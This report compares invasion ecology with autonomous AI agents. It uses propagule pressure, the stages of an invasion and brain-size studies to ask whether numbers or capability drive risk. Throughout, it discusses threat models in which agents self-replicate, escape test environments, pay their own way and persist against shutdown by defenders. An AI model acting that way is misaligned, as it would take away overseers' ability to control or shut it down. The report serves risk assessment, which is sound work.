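# Numbers versus intelligence as drivers of risk from autonomous AI agents

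## The question and the terms it needs

Invasion ecology is the study of species that people carry beyond their native range. Many of these introductions fail, but some produce lasting populations. For a long time, ecologists tried to explain the difference by the species' traits, such as how fast they reproduce and how specialised they are. Simberloff (2009), in *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, noted that most studies had taken this approach, while the evidence increasingly pointed to a simpler explanation, which was how many individuals people release and how often. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, write that this effect appears so regularly that some ecologists treat it as a "null model", the baseline to rule out before crediting a species' success to its traits.

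An autonomous AI agent is an AI model with tools, memory and a compute budget that pursues a task over many steps without a person directing each one. People who assess these agents usually start by asking how capable a single model is. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), for example, measures the risk of self-replication by how often an agent completes a sequence of steps that ends with a working copy of itself on another machine. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability to track. The UK AI Security Institute tests for it as a precursor to AI systems evading human control.

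A single agent's completion rate is the same whether one agent is running or ten thousand. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) points out that OpenAI ran about ten thousand at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If numbers matter for agents the way they matter for birds and fish, a model too weak to trigger any safeguard could still be dangerous when run as many agents, and a threat model built on tests of single agents would miss that danger. Whether numbers do matter in this way is harder to determine than the analogy suggests, and much of the difficulty comes from the terms used.

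### The terms

Autonomy comes in degrees. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) separates semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, from fully autonomous ones, the most advanced of which write and run their own code beyond any constraints set in advance. In this report, a coding model counts as an autonomous agent when it is told in the evening to find and repair every failing test in a codebase by morning, but not when it proposes an edit and waits for approval.

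Capability is how likely a single agent is to succeed at a given task. If an agent sets up a working copy of itself on a second server in 30 of 100 attempts, its capability at that task is 0.3. Capability is the measurable stand-in for "intelligence", which is too vague to put into a calculation. It is specific to a task, and a score on one task can be a terrible guide to another. Sourbut's *Invading Australia* tells how Australian sugarcane farmers in the early 20th century had a beetle problem, and somebody confirmed that a South American toad would eat the beetles. People brought in about a hundred cane toads, bred them and released them. The toads were nearly useless against the beetles, which live at the top of the cane, because cane toads climb badly, but they still colonised Queensland. An agent could likewise be poor at the work its operator gave it and good at staying online, or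 the reverse.

A population is the set of agents active at one time that could help to add further agents. The definition follows Crawley and Tanaka, and their counting rules are worth knowing, because headline figures for "number of agents" mix quite different things:

- A copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) sitting on a disk does not count. Neither does a machine with nothing running on it.
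- Moving or restarting an agent adds nobody.
- A controller and its internal subagents count as one member when they act as one system.
- An AI system that was already running elsewhere counts from the moment it joins in and can help to add more.

If one controller directs 40 subagents and has recruited one outside agent, and three stolen copies of its weights sit on idle disks, the population is two. OpenAI's ten thousand agents might count as far fewer under the same rules, depending on how tightly the company linked them.

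A population is established once it sustains itself without further releases. Cassey and colleagues use the word in the same way, and add that an established population does not necessarily spread. If a hobbyist keeps 50 agents running on rented servers and restarts the crashed ones every morning, those agents are not established, however long the arrangement lasts. They would be established if they paid their own bills and replaced their own losses.

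Propagule pressure is the ecologists' measure of introduction effort. A propagule is a group of individuals arriving together, and Cassey and colleagues split the measure into propagule size (individuals per introduction), propagule number (separate introductions) and the combination of both. According to the US National Academies, for example, salmon and their relatives are far more likely to colonise a lake when people stock more of them or stock them more often. For agents, one operator starting 500 on a single day has a propagule size of 500 and a propagule number of one. Fifty operators starting ten each, on different days and with different providers, also add up to 500. A threat modeller should not treat the two as equal, because one alert administrator might end the first release in an afternoon but would have little effect on the second. Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn, in *The more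 you introduce the more you get*, counted at least three distinct definitions of "propagule pressure" in ecology, so figures from different studies may not measure the same thing.

"Release" can also mislead, because it has two meanings. AI companies release a model when they put it on sale. In the ecological sense, a release is an event in which agents begin to run outside anyone's effective control. A single product launch could lead to no releases of this second kind, or to thousands.

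A threat model describes what could cause harm, by what route and against which defences. A well-known example is Google DeepMind's "self-proliferation" model. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes it as a loop in which an AI system earns money, acquires resources, and copies and improves itself, and the larger fleet of agents then earns more money. The number of agents grows because of what the first agent can do, so the model doesn't need to specify how many there were at the start. A threat model describes a scenario, but assessing risk also requires the scenario's likelihood and consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses this three-part definition of risk, which Kaplan and Garrick gave in 1981.

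### The stages of an invasion

Ecologists once had two main ways of describing an invasion. Plant ecologists mostly asked whether an individual plant could arrive, survive and set seed, while animal ecologists mostly asked whether a small population would last. The difference will look familiar to readers of AI evaluations. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, by Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, merged the two approaches into one sequence of stages with barriers between them. IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, defines invasion stages likewise. The sequence below uses "release" for the stage the framework calls introduction, adds impact at the end, and sets a counterpart for AI agents beside each stage.

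| Stage | A species | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | People carry it past a geographical barrier | A model reaches computers that its developer does not run, for instance because someone publishes or steals the weights |
| Release | It gets past the cage, fence or flowerpot | Agents start running where nobody responsible for them can simply switch them off |
| Establishment | The population replaces its own losses over several generations | Agents add new agents at least as fast as they lose old ones, round after round, with no further launches |
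| Spread | Descendants reach new places, with less and less familiar conditions | Agents gain a footing with other providers, on other software, against other defenders |
| Impact | Damage to wildlife, farms or health | Theft, sabotage, seized computing power |

Most house plants stop after transport. They live thousands of miles from their native range but never grow outside a pot. A model that a customer runs inside a locked-down company network is in roughly the same position. Other species skip a barrier, such as the marine animals that ships carry in ballast water, which are never held in captivity. Agents can skip more barriers than animals can. For example, someone with a stolen key to a developer's paid service can run extra agents on the developer's own machines without moving any weights.

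Release can happen in two ways, which correspond to the two threat models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A person may deliberately deploy self-replicating agents as a worm, or an agent may begin replicating on its own initiative. The ecologists' question fits the worm better, because the person who launches it can choose the propagule pressure, within a budget, by deciding how many copies to release and how often. When a single agent escapes from a test environment, the release consists of one copy.

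Most of the confusion is about establishment. Blackburn and colleagues stress that individuals can survive and reproduce in a new place while the population still dies out, because its long-run growth rate is negative. Crawley and Tanaka make the same point about AI. Successfully adding an agent does not by itself create a self-sustaining population, because additions have to outpace losses. If 100 agents each reliably made one copy a month while defenders shut down half of all running agents each week, the agents would score perfectly on a replication test but be gone within a few months. Like the evidence plant ecologists use, a completion rate helps show whether an individual can clear a barrier, but assessing establishment also requires the loss rate.

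A failed introduction is also weak evidence that later ones will fail. Blackburn and colleagues illustrate this with starlings, which failed to establish in New York before a later introduction succeeded. Similarly, if a handful of escaped agents fails to persist, that is mildly reassuring about escapes of that size but is little evidence about larger ones.

Blackburn and colleagues deliberately left impact out of their framework. They note that a species can do harm without establishing a population, as a single fox did on Garden Island in Western Australia. Ecologists have also described some established, widespread species as benign, although Blackburn and colleagues suspect that in most such cases nobody has found the damage yet. The finding about numbers has the same limit, because propagule pressure predicts whether a population establishes, not whether it does harm. Using that finding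 to argue that a million weak agents would be catastrophic therefore requires a separate argument about harm.

### Three claims that people merge

"More agents are more dangerous" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that a larger group of agents is more likely to persist. A small group can die out through bad luck alone, and a larger group can survive more of it, even if its members are not clever and do not cooperate. Of the three claims, this is the only one that the ecological data address directly, and they support it for animals and plants.

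Another is about joint ability, meaning that a group of agents can do things that one agent cannot. The agents might make more attempts, or they might divide the work and share what they find. Cooperation of the second kind drives Crawley and Tanaka's model, in which a large enough group multiplies but a small group of the same agents dies out. Evidence for joint ability has to come from measuring AI agents in groups, not from counts of released starlings.

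The remaining claim is that more agents do more damage. Holden Karnofsky makes a version of it when he argues that enough copies of a merely human-level AI could overpower humanity, although his argument also depends on the copies' joint ability.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Two hundred cheap agents mining cryptocurrency on forgotten servers could persist for years, achieve nothing difficult and do no more harm than using some of their hosts' electricity. Ten thousand agents in a company's data centre can solve a problem that none of them could solve alone, then be shut down when the budget runs out. One agent with the wrong permissions can wipe a hospital's records, a case that resembles the fox on Garden Island.

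Some existing risk models already estimate the quantities separately. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which deals with human attackers who use AI, estimates how many times a year each actor attacks, how likely each required tactic is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does, then combines the estimates by simulation. This structure also suits agents. But if joint ability is real, the chance of success depends on how many agents take part, and a modeller who estimates the quantities independently will get the wrong answer for large groups.

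### Who has raised the question for AI

The idea that AI of modest ability could be dangerous if it multiplies has several sources. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, argue that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution, either with humans as breeders or in an open environment where nobody controls reproduction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, summarises why they expect trouble well before AI matches human intelligence: AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicator will eventually divert some that people need. Their forecast is disputed, but even a critic, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), agrees that the debate focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence. *Modelling the Threat from AI* reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the definition of life, and describes energy-seeking,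 self-reproducing agents that become invasive "well below superintelligent levels". Sourbut uses Australia's toads and other introduced species as an analogy to argue that replicators are very hard to recall.

No known AI study applies the ecologists' data on how many individuals people released, and what became of them, to AI agents. The closest work draws on other parts of biology. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three risk indicators from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) uses evolutionary theory to show that a steady supply of new unauthorised agents can build up a large population even when every lineage in it eventually dies out, a result close to propagule pressure. Crawley and Tanaka borrow the Allee effect, in which individuals do better in larger groups. That effect is one possible reason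 why release numbers matter for animals, but Crawley and Tanaka don't use the release records.

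## How strongly the number introduced predicts establishment

Most introduced populations die out within a few generations. According to *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, about 10% of invasive weed introductions succeed, as do up to 30% of deliberate releases for conservation or pest control. People choose suitable sites for deliberate releases in advance, yet most still fail, so the cause must often be something about the founding groups themselves.

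### Why small groups die out

The simplest reason small groups fail more often is bad luck. If each bird has a 50% chance of dying in its first winter, independently of the others, a group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of losing every bird, while a group of 40 has about a one in a trillion chance. Founders also need mates, and a group of four has a 1 in 8 chance of being all male or all female.

Bad weather hits the whole group at once, so extra founders help less against it than against independent deaths. *The spread of non‐native species* lists extreme weather, floods and fires among the main factors that determine whether a small introduction survives. A flood that covers the whole release site can drown 40 birds as easily as four, so a second group in another valley helps more than extra birds at the same site.

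The Allee effect adds to these problems. Individuals in a sparse population struggle to find mates, and species that forage or fend off predators together lose that advantage.

Inbreeding also threatens small groups. When few founders arrive, relatives soon breed with each other, and their offspring tend to be less healthy. The damage takes time to appear. In the laboratory populations of *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*, extinctions came after a delay of three to five generations, which suggests a genetic cause. But some small groups establish despite inbreeding. *Genomic Reconstruction of the Successful Establishment of a Feralized Bovine Population* describes cattle on Amsterdam Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, that went wild and established a population from a small founding herd.

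AI agents share only some of these problems. They can crash one by one, as birds can die one by one in winter, and a cloud provider can stop all the agents on an account at once by suspending it, as a flood can kill a whole group of birds. But an agent can copy itself without a mate, and inbreeding has no obvious equivalent. These differences are a reason to expect numbers to matter somewhat less for agents than for birds.

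### How numbers became the default explanation

Darwin noticed that European species had overrun New Zealand, while hardly any species from the southern hemisphere had gone wild in Europe. He concluded that British species stood "much higher in the scale". Colautti (2003), in *Propagule pressure*, points out that Darwin had not seriously considered the most basic explanation, that people may have carried far more species from Britain to New Zealand than in the other direction.

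Anyone comparing AI models could make Darwin's mistake. If one model is involved in most incidents of agents operating outside human control, it may be unusually capable, or it may just be the model most people run.

Colautti calls this kind of distortion a "propagule bias" and argues that researchers should rule it out before they credit a species' traits or its new habitat. In 2005, after a long search had found few consistent predictors, Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn proposed in *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion* that propagule pressure was a key reason why some introductions succeed and others fail. The journal version of Colautti's argument, published in 2006, included the "null model" label and a count of published results. Only about 29% of the studies in the count had considered propagule pressure, but it was a significant predictor in 55 of 64 cases.

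Simberloff then linked the statistics to the reasons introduced populations fail. A large release mainly protects against chance deaths, while repeated releases mainly protect against bad conditions at any one time or place. Continued arrivals can also repair the genetic damage caused by starting with few individuals.

By 2009, ecologists had a plausible mechanism and many statistically significant results. But counting significant results doesn't measure the size of the effect. A threat modeller needs to know how much the chance of establishment rises when a hundred founders are introduced instead of ten.

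### The 2018 meta-analysis

Cassey and colleagues estimated the size of the effect from 56 studies, which met their criteria out of about 3,000 papers found and yielded 96 effect sizes. To compare results from very different studies, they converted each effect size to a transformed correlation coefficient, where zero means no relationship. The average was 0.47, with a 95% credible interval (the range that very probably contains the true value) of 0.34 to 0.59.

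The 0.47 converts back to an ordinary correlation of about 0.44. Squaring that gives 0.19, which is usually interpreted to mean that the number introduced accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in outcomes. That is a lot for a single variable across beetles, trees and pheasants, but most of the variation comes from other things.

The average hides large differences between results. Two patterns in them matter here:

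- **Other predictors weaken the effect.** Studies that looked only at numbers found larger effects than studies that also included other variables. Numbers may partly stand in for something else, such as how many young a species has each year. There is also a duller statistical reason, which is that correlated predictors have to share the credit.
- **Plants show a weaker effect than animals.** Cassey and colleagues suggest that many successful alien plants can reproduce without a partner, so a small start hurts them less. Agents that copy themselves resemble these plants more than they resemble birds.

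The effect was about as strong in global surveys as in small field plots, and as strong in experiments as in historical records. Cassey and colleagues also found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

The most useful figure for a calculation comes from experiments, in which researchers set the number of founders themselves and don't have to rely on Victorian records. In the eleven experimental studies that supplied raw data on which populations survived, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 11.1, with an interval of 7.0 to 18.5.

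Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 10% chance is odds of 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 11.1 gives odds of 1.23, which convert back to a probability of 1.23/2.23, or about 55%. The ends of the interval give 44% and 67%. By the same formula, doubling the number of founders roughly doubles the odds.

In the experiments behind the 11.1 multiplier, a population counted as established if it was still alive after a set period of more than one generation, which is a lower bar than sustaining itself indefinitely. The experiments also covered only animals, mostly invertebrates. The effect is weaker in plants, so 11.1 is probably too high for anything that reproduces by copying.

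Most of the rise in the chance of establishment happened between 10 and 100 founders. Populations near the bottom of that range usually failed, and those near the top usually succeeded, though never with certainty. Beyond about 100, extra founders made little difference. If agents followed the same curve, going from 10 to 100 would raise their chance of establishment far more than going from 100 to 10,000.

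We have no reason to think that the steep part of the curve falls at the same numbers for agents as for introduced species. But the curve must still flatten, because a probability can't exceed one. The ecological evidence therefore doesn't show that a million agents are much more likely to establish than a thousand. That would be true only if a thousand agents were still at serious risk of dying out.

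### The dispute over the bird records

Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, question whether the effect is real. They reanalyzed a published database of 832 bird introductions. They reasoned that if the number released matters at all, it should matter most in very small groups, but they found no trend among the 227 releases of 2 to 10 birds. Pairs established 27% of the time and groups of ten 24%. They also found no significant trend when they sorted all 832 introductions into 38 size categories.

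Their own published counts tell against the conclusion. Adding up the 38 categories gives:

| Birds released | Introductions | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 227 | 64 | 28% |
| 11–100 | 308 | 105 | 34% |
| More than 100 | 297 | 142 | 48% |

The gap between the smallest and largest groups is 20 percentage points, nearly five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

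*The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, a reply in the same journal, found that Moulton and Cropper missed the trend mainly because they didn't weight their 38 categories properly. Some contain 4 introductions and one contains 227, so a sound analysis has to give the large categories more weight. With the right weights, the same categories show a highly significant trend. Moulton and Cropper had also run the standard analysis on the individual releases and found a significant positive slope. They set it aside because the records lump together many species, places and years, and because a large sample can make a trivial effect look significant, though a rise from 28% to 48% isn't trivial.

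The test on releases of 2 to 10 birds is weak for different reasons. The relationship is S-shaped, and this range covers only the flat part at the bottom. The sample of 227 releases is also small. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that even if the true trend were as steep as the re-analysis estimated for the whole database, a test on these releases would miss it more than 60% of the time.

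The records of tiny releases are also unreliable. *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common than believed* (King and Reed, 2016) traced 23 reported bird successes from 30 or fewer founders back to the original sources and found that only two were genuine. The figure of "10 to 20" red-whiskered bulbuls colonising Miami, for example, was a later guess, worked out backwards from how fast the population might have grown. One of the two genuine cases was a dozen or so canaries on Midway Atoll, where people had removed the cats beforehand and then fed the birds for years. King and Reed checked only successes, so their study doesn't show how many failed releases were also miscounted. Still, if some of the "successful pairs" in the database were really dozens of birds, that alone would help to flatten the trend.

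Moulton and Cropper have a fair complaint about the large releases. A recorded total can include birds that people added after the population had already established. Managers often topped up game birds to please hunters, and the database lists 4,114,235 common pheasants as a single figure. This could create a false effect, because successful populations would collect more releases. The researchers who did the re-analysis reply that earlier work found no consistent tendency for success to attract further releases, and that numbers still predict the outcome when birds arrived in a single release. They had published on this database before and were defending their own position. But the experiments can't have this problem, and they also show the effect.

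On whether the effect exists, the re-analysis has clearly the better case. Its size is another matter. After allowing for the type of bird and the location, the re-analysis puts the slope at 0.96, which means that a tenfold rise in founders multiplies the odds by about 2.6. That is far below 11.1, and the difference would dominate any forecast:

| Chance of establishment before a tenfold rise | After, using the experiments (×11.1) | After, using the bird records (×2.6) |
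|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% | 22% |
| 50% | 92% | 72% |

The gap could be due to errors in the historical counts, since random errors usually make a trend look weaker than it is. It could also arise because many of the bird releases involved far more than 100 founders, and at that size extra birds add little to the chance of establishment. A modeller applying an ecological figure to agents should run the calculation with both multipliers, since neither comes from anything like software.

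### Where numbers are not enough

Moulton and Cropper have a stronger case when they say that numbers are not the main reason introductions fail. The re-analysis accepts this, and rejects the suggestion that its authors ever claimed otherwise. In its model, numbers explain about 12.5% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the type of bird and the location brings the total to 48%. It also cites a global study of birds in which numbers were the strongest single variable, but the features of the location together explained the most.

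Introductions can fail in some places almost regardless of number. Common pheasants failed in nine southeastern US states no matter how many birds people released, and 85,000 chukar partridges released in Minnesota left no lasting population. Of 13 game birds that failed everywhere in the continental United States, ten succeeded somewhere else in the world, so poor colonizing ability alone doesn't explain most of these failures. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* (Moulton and Cropper, 2014) also found that location mattered for songbirds, because the success of 13 species released in New Zealand, Australia and the United States differed significantly between the three countries.

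The pattern extends beyond birds. *Herping the African Continent*, a review of alien reptiles and amphibians, concludes that a species won't establish in an unsuitable climate, no matter how many individuals are introduced or how often. For instance, the green iguana could live in western and central Africa but not in the south.

Introducing more individuals can partly compensate for mediocre conditions. *Synergistic Effects of Microenvironmental Heterogeneity and Propagule Pressure* reports that, in a field experiment with an invasive wetland plant, the number of seeds sown was the strongest predictor of establishment. Sowing more seeds partly offset the effect of dry ground because it raised the chance that one would land in a damp spot.

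Whether conditions for agents are poor or impossible depends largely on whether their population can gain members faster than it loses them. If it can't do this anywhere, releasing more agents only delays the point at which the population dies out. If it could grow on a few badly defended servers, a larger release is more likely to reach one. An analyst who counts agents but ignores the environment will overestimate the danger in the first case and may underestimate it in the second.

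### Whether New Zealand drives the result

Much of the early evidence came from New Zealand, where 19th-century settlers' clubs called acclimatisation societies released European birds and mammals and kept unusually detailed records. Researchers repeatedly analysed these records and found that the number of animals released strongly affected establishment. Critics suspected that the whole theory depended on this one set of records.

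Moulton, Cropper and Avery (2012) argued in *Historical records of passerine introductions to New Zealand* that the records were too flawed to show that the number of birds introduced predicts establishment. Two other articles claimed to have found bird introductions that earlier compilers had missed, and critics cited these as further proof that the data were unreliable. But Pipek et al. (2015) examined the supposed new records and found that most of the information was incorrect.

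Cassey and colleagues tested the suspicion. Eight of their 56 studies used the New Zealand birds, and they grouped these so that repeated analyses of the same releases would not count as independent evidence. The effect was 0.74 in New Zealand (interval 0.48 to 0.99) and 0.47 overall. Because the intervals overlap, they concluded that there was no evidence of a notably larger effect in New Zealand.

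That conclusion is a bit generous, because overlapping intervals don't show that two effects are equal. The New Zealand figure could well be higher, and a modeller shouldn't use it as a typical value. But it can't explain the general finding, because the 11 experimental studies don't use the historical records.

### One large release or many small ones

The same number of founders can arrive all at once or in batches. Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, tested whether this matters with 842 populations of red flour beetles. They kept the beetles in small boxes of corn flour, on which the beetles grow poorly, and scheduled 20 founders for every population. Some boxes got all 20 at the start. Others got ten in each of two generations, five in each of four, or four in each of five.

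By the seventh generation, about 98% of the populations on the best small-batch schedule were alive, compared with about 80% of those that began with a single release. In 104 of the 602 boxes that received more than one batch, a later batch restarted a population that had died, and one box needed restarting three times.

Part of the advantage came from timing, however. The single-release populations had had seven generations to die out, while some of the others had received new beetles much more recently. When Koontz and colleagues compared populations three generations after their last release, the best small-batch schedule reached 99%, but its difference from the single release was no longer statistically significant. So repeated releases clearly keep a population going while they continue, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that they make it better able to survive alone.

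Other studies conflict on whether several small releases or fewer, larger ones work better, and the Allee effect seems to explain some of the conflict. If a group needs 15 members to function, for example, three batches of five may each fail before the next arrives. Koontz and colleagues describe simulations in which several small releases did better when individuals could manage alone, but fewer, larger releases did better when individuals needed others. One large release also did better than several small ones in an experiment that kept the total number of animals constant, using a small shrimp-like species.

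Separate releases have the clearest advantage when they are in different places and a disaster can wipe out a whole site. Milder changes in conditions matter less. Koontz and colleagues varied the quality of the flour in half of their boxes, by about as much as conditions vary in nature, and saw no effect on survival by the seventh generation.

Microbes are a closer comparison to software because they reproduce by copying themselves. *Translating macroecological models to predict microbial establishment probability* modelled the release of an engineered soil bacterium on crops, using a curve fitted to experiments. The modelled chance of establishment rose with repeated applications up to about the fifth, then levelled off. Increasing the dose helped only when the dose was very low.

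Across the whole literature, Cassey and colleagues found no difference between the effects of release size and the number of releases. But they had only 14 results on the number of releases, compared with 56 on release size, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

Many small releases of agents can be more or less dangerous than one large release, depending on whether the agents need each other. If each agent can earn money and copy itself alone, the fifty small operators in the earlier example are harder to stop than the single large one. If the agents survive only by working together, the single release of 500 is more dangerous, provided that they can find each other before somebody suspends the account.

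## What species traits, including intelligence, add once numbers are known

Ecologists have found some traits that make a species a good invader. In *Progress in invasion biology* (2001), Kolar and Lodge reviewed the early quantitative studies. Besides the effect of numbers on birds, they reported that plants were more likely to become invasive if they had already invaded somewhere else and could reproduce vegetatively, that is, grow a new plant from a piece of an old one. Researchers have had more trouble finding traits that predict invasion across all groups of species.

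### How traits compare with numbers

For a 2006 article, Colautti and two co-authors went through about 1,000 abstracts and tallied the results for 13 species traits. Only three had a consistent link with success: seeds that germinate well, many offspring, and a habitat similar to that of native species. The number introduced, by contrast, mattered in 55 of 64 results.

Side by side, "3 of 13" and "55 of 64" make traits look hopeless. But 3 of 13 is a share of traits, while 55 of 64 is a share of results. Four of the 13 traits had too few studies to test at all. And 49 of the 64 results on numbers came from studies of why some habitats have more invaders than others, which is a different question from why some species succeed. The counts from studies that compared species are much closer:

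| Predictor | Results in its favour |
|---|---|
| Number introduced | 13 of 15 |
| Many offspring | 9 of 12 |
| Good germination | 6 of 8 |
| Widespread or invasive elsewhere | 6 of 6 |

Numbers rank slightly above fertility in this tally, but a few new studies could reverse the order. The tally also counted only results that researchers chose to report in their abstracts, so it probably misses many cases where a predictor made no difference.

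A broader set of 49 studies, which together tested 115 characteristics in seven groups including insects and shellfish, found similar results. Only three predictors were supported in at least four independent data sets with no contrary result: the number of individuals, a good match of climate or habitat, and past success as an invader.

Capellini, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success*, cite evidence that a species' success in one place strongly predicts its success in others. Past success doesn't identify any particular trait, but a species that keeps establishing in different places presumably has some trait that helps. When an otherwise successful species fails somewhere, the usual reasons are an unsuitable habitat or a small introduction effort. However, some species may succeed in many places because people release many of them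 in each place, and Colautti lists "invasive elsewhere" among the traits that this could distort.

For AI agents, the equivalent of past success would be a record of the same agent persisting in several different environments. That record could be more useful than a checklist of skills, since ecologists' checklists have performed badly.

Prediction may be easier within a single group and region. Kolar and Lodge built statistical risk models of this narrower kind in *Ecological Predictions and Risk Assessment for Alien Fishes in North America*. Colautti considers such models a significant advance but warns that they can fail when imports start to come from new places. A model fitted to one year's AI agents could fail in the same way when people switch to new agents the next year.

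Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence that traits matter, because the researchers choose the founders. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* describes 108 populations of a parasitic wasp, each started with between 1 and 20 mated females. The wasps came from three identical-looking strains of one species, collected in Taiwan, in Vietnam and on Réunion, and the strain affected whether a population died out within five generations. Founder numbers also mattered, mainly in small habitats, where populations with few founders were more likely to die out. Simulations can also vary numbers and traits separately. In one by Vedder and colleagues (2021), both the number of arrivals and a particular set of traits affected invasion success.

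### Whether cleverer animals establish better

Intelligence is the most relevant trait for a comparison with AI. No single intelligence test works for species as different as hedgehogs and deer, so researchers use relative brain size, or how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body weight. In theory, animals with relatively larger brains can change their behaviour more easily, which helps them find unfamiliar food and avoid unfamiliar predators.

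In some animal groups, brain size predicts how well species succeed when introduced to new environments. Earlier work found this in birds, first in New Zealand and later worldwide, and *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) found it in mammals. *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) extended the test to reptiles and amphibians. John Drake's work on fishes, summarised in the University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species*, found no effect. Neither did a study of parrots in the United States, reported in *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*.

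| Group | Sample | Allowance for introduction effort | Did larger-brained species do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 66 species, about 440 introductions | Individuals released | Yes |
| Reptiles and amphibians | 72 species, 561 introductions | Number of separate attempts | Yes in six of seven regions, no in Australasia |
| Fishes | 39 species | None | No effect found |
| Parrots | Species seen in the mainland US | None | No effect found |

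The mammal study is the most useful because it controlled for the number of individuals released. In its final model, relative brain size has a coefficient of 1.94, with a standard error of 0.64. Brain size is on a logarithmic scale, but the base is unclear. Doubling a species' brain size without changing its body weight would multiply the odds of establishment by about 1.8 if the logarithms are base 10, or 3.8 if they are natural. About 77% of the introductions succeeded, and from that rate a doubling would raise the chance of success to 86% or 93%, respectively.

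That is a worthwhile advantage, although doubling brain size is a big change. The number of animals released had even stronger statistical support in the same model. Body weight, number of young per year, mating system and the size of the native range had no clear effect. So for mammals, intelligence helps even after accounting for numbers.

The reptile and amphibian result is less certain than "six of seven regions" suggests. In three of the six, the statistical intervals included zero, and two of those three had only one or two recorded failures. Counting attempts is also cruder than counting animals, because an attempt with two frogs counts the same as one with two hundred.

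In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest, but can't show, that this is because a large brain uses a lot of energy, which could be a handicap where food is scarce. AI agents face a similar trade-off, since a more capable model usually costs more to run. If an agent has to earn enough to pay for its own computing, a cheap model that earns little could outlast an expensive one that earns more.

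The negative results are weak evidence. The fish sample was small, at 39 species, and Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* doesn't list the number of fish people introduced among the variables. Fishes that provide parental care, by guarding their eggs or bearing live young, did establish more often. The parrot researchers call their model "cursory". Its only significant predictor was the time since a species first arrived, which might partly reflect how many birds had escaped by then. Parrots also have large brains for birds, so a comparison among parrots leaves out most of the range of bird brain sizes.

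Birds that reached islands without human help are a better counterexample. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* found that families with larger brains were no more likely to have island species. The colonists' ancestors didn't have unusually large brains either, and the larger brains of island birds seem to have evolved after they arrived. But these birds had to cross an ocean before they could establish, and intelligence doesn't make up for being unable to fly that far. Birds introduced by people don't face that obstacle, so they are a better test of whether larger brains help a species establish.

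Overall, the evidence suggests that intelligence moderately benefits land animals, so traits probably still matter once the numbers are known.

### Why traits can look weaker than they are

People have introduced mammals that were easy to find, transport and breed, or good to hunt, and these tended to be species that multiply quickly. Capellini and colleagues compared 172 introduced species with 346 that nobody had introduced, and found that the introduced species had larger and more frequent litters and longer reproductive lives.

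This selection hides part of a trait's effect. If most of the slow breeders never leave home, a study of introductions compares fast breeders with slightly faster ones. Statisticians call the problem restriction of range, and a standard formula estimates its size. Suppose a trait has a correlation *r* with success across all species, and the released species have only a fraction *u* of the full spread in that trait. The correlation among the released species is then:

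r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A trait with a true correlation of 0.6 with outcomes would be more important than numbers, whose correlation was about 0.44 in the 2018 meta-analysis. If the released species cover a fifth of the trait's full spread, the formula gives an observed correlation of 0.15, so the trait would seem to explain about 2% of the variation in outcomes instead of 36%. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, so these figures are only a guide.

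Among the mammals that people did release, each extra offspring per litter still raised the relative chance of establishment by about 4% and of later spread by about 5%. The number of places where people had introduced a species also mattered, partly because Capellini and colleagues counted a species as successful if it had established anywhere at least once. A species released in 20 places therefore had 20 chances to qualify.

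Propagule bias, which may have misled Darwin, can also make a trait look more important than it is. Colautti's example is flowering rush, a water plant from Europe and Asia that has spread around the Great Lakes. The widespread form has larger flowers than the rarer one, but it seems to be common because people introduced more of it. The larger flowers are unlikely to have helped it invade, since this form produces very few viable seeds.

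Sol and colleagues found that the mammals people introduced had brains of ordinary size for their weight, so people's choice of species probably neither created nor hid the brain-size effect.

A more serious restriction is that all the released species, such as rabbits, starlings and toads, can feed themselves and reproduce without human help, at least in their native range. An animal that couldn't would never have become a species. Mules, for example, can feed themselves but are almost always sterile, so even 10,000 of them released on good pasture would die out within a few decades. Ecologists have no reason to include mules in a database of introductions. The ability to sustain a population therefore hardly varies in their data, so a statistical analysis can't detect its effect.

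A species' ability to replace its losses varies a little by place, so one that thrives at home may fail elsewhere. Those cases support the argument. The 85,000 chukar partridges released in Minnesota presumably couldn't replace their losses there, and they died out despite their numbers.

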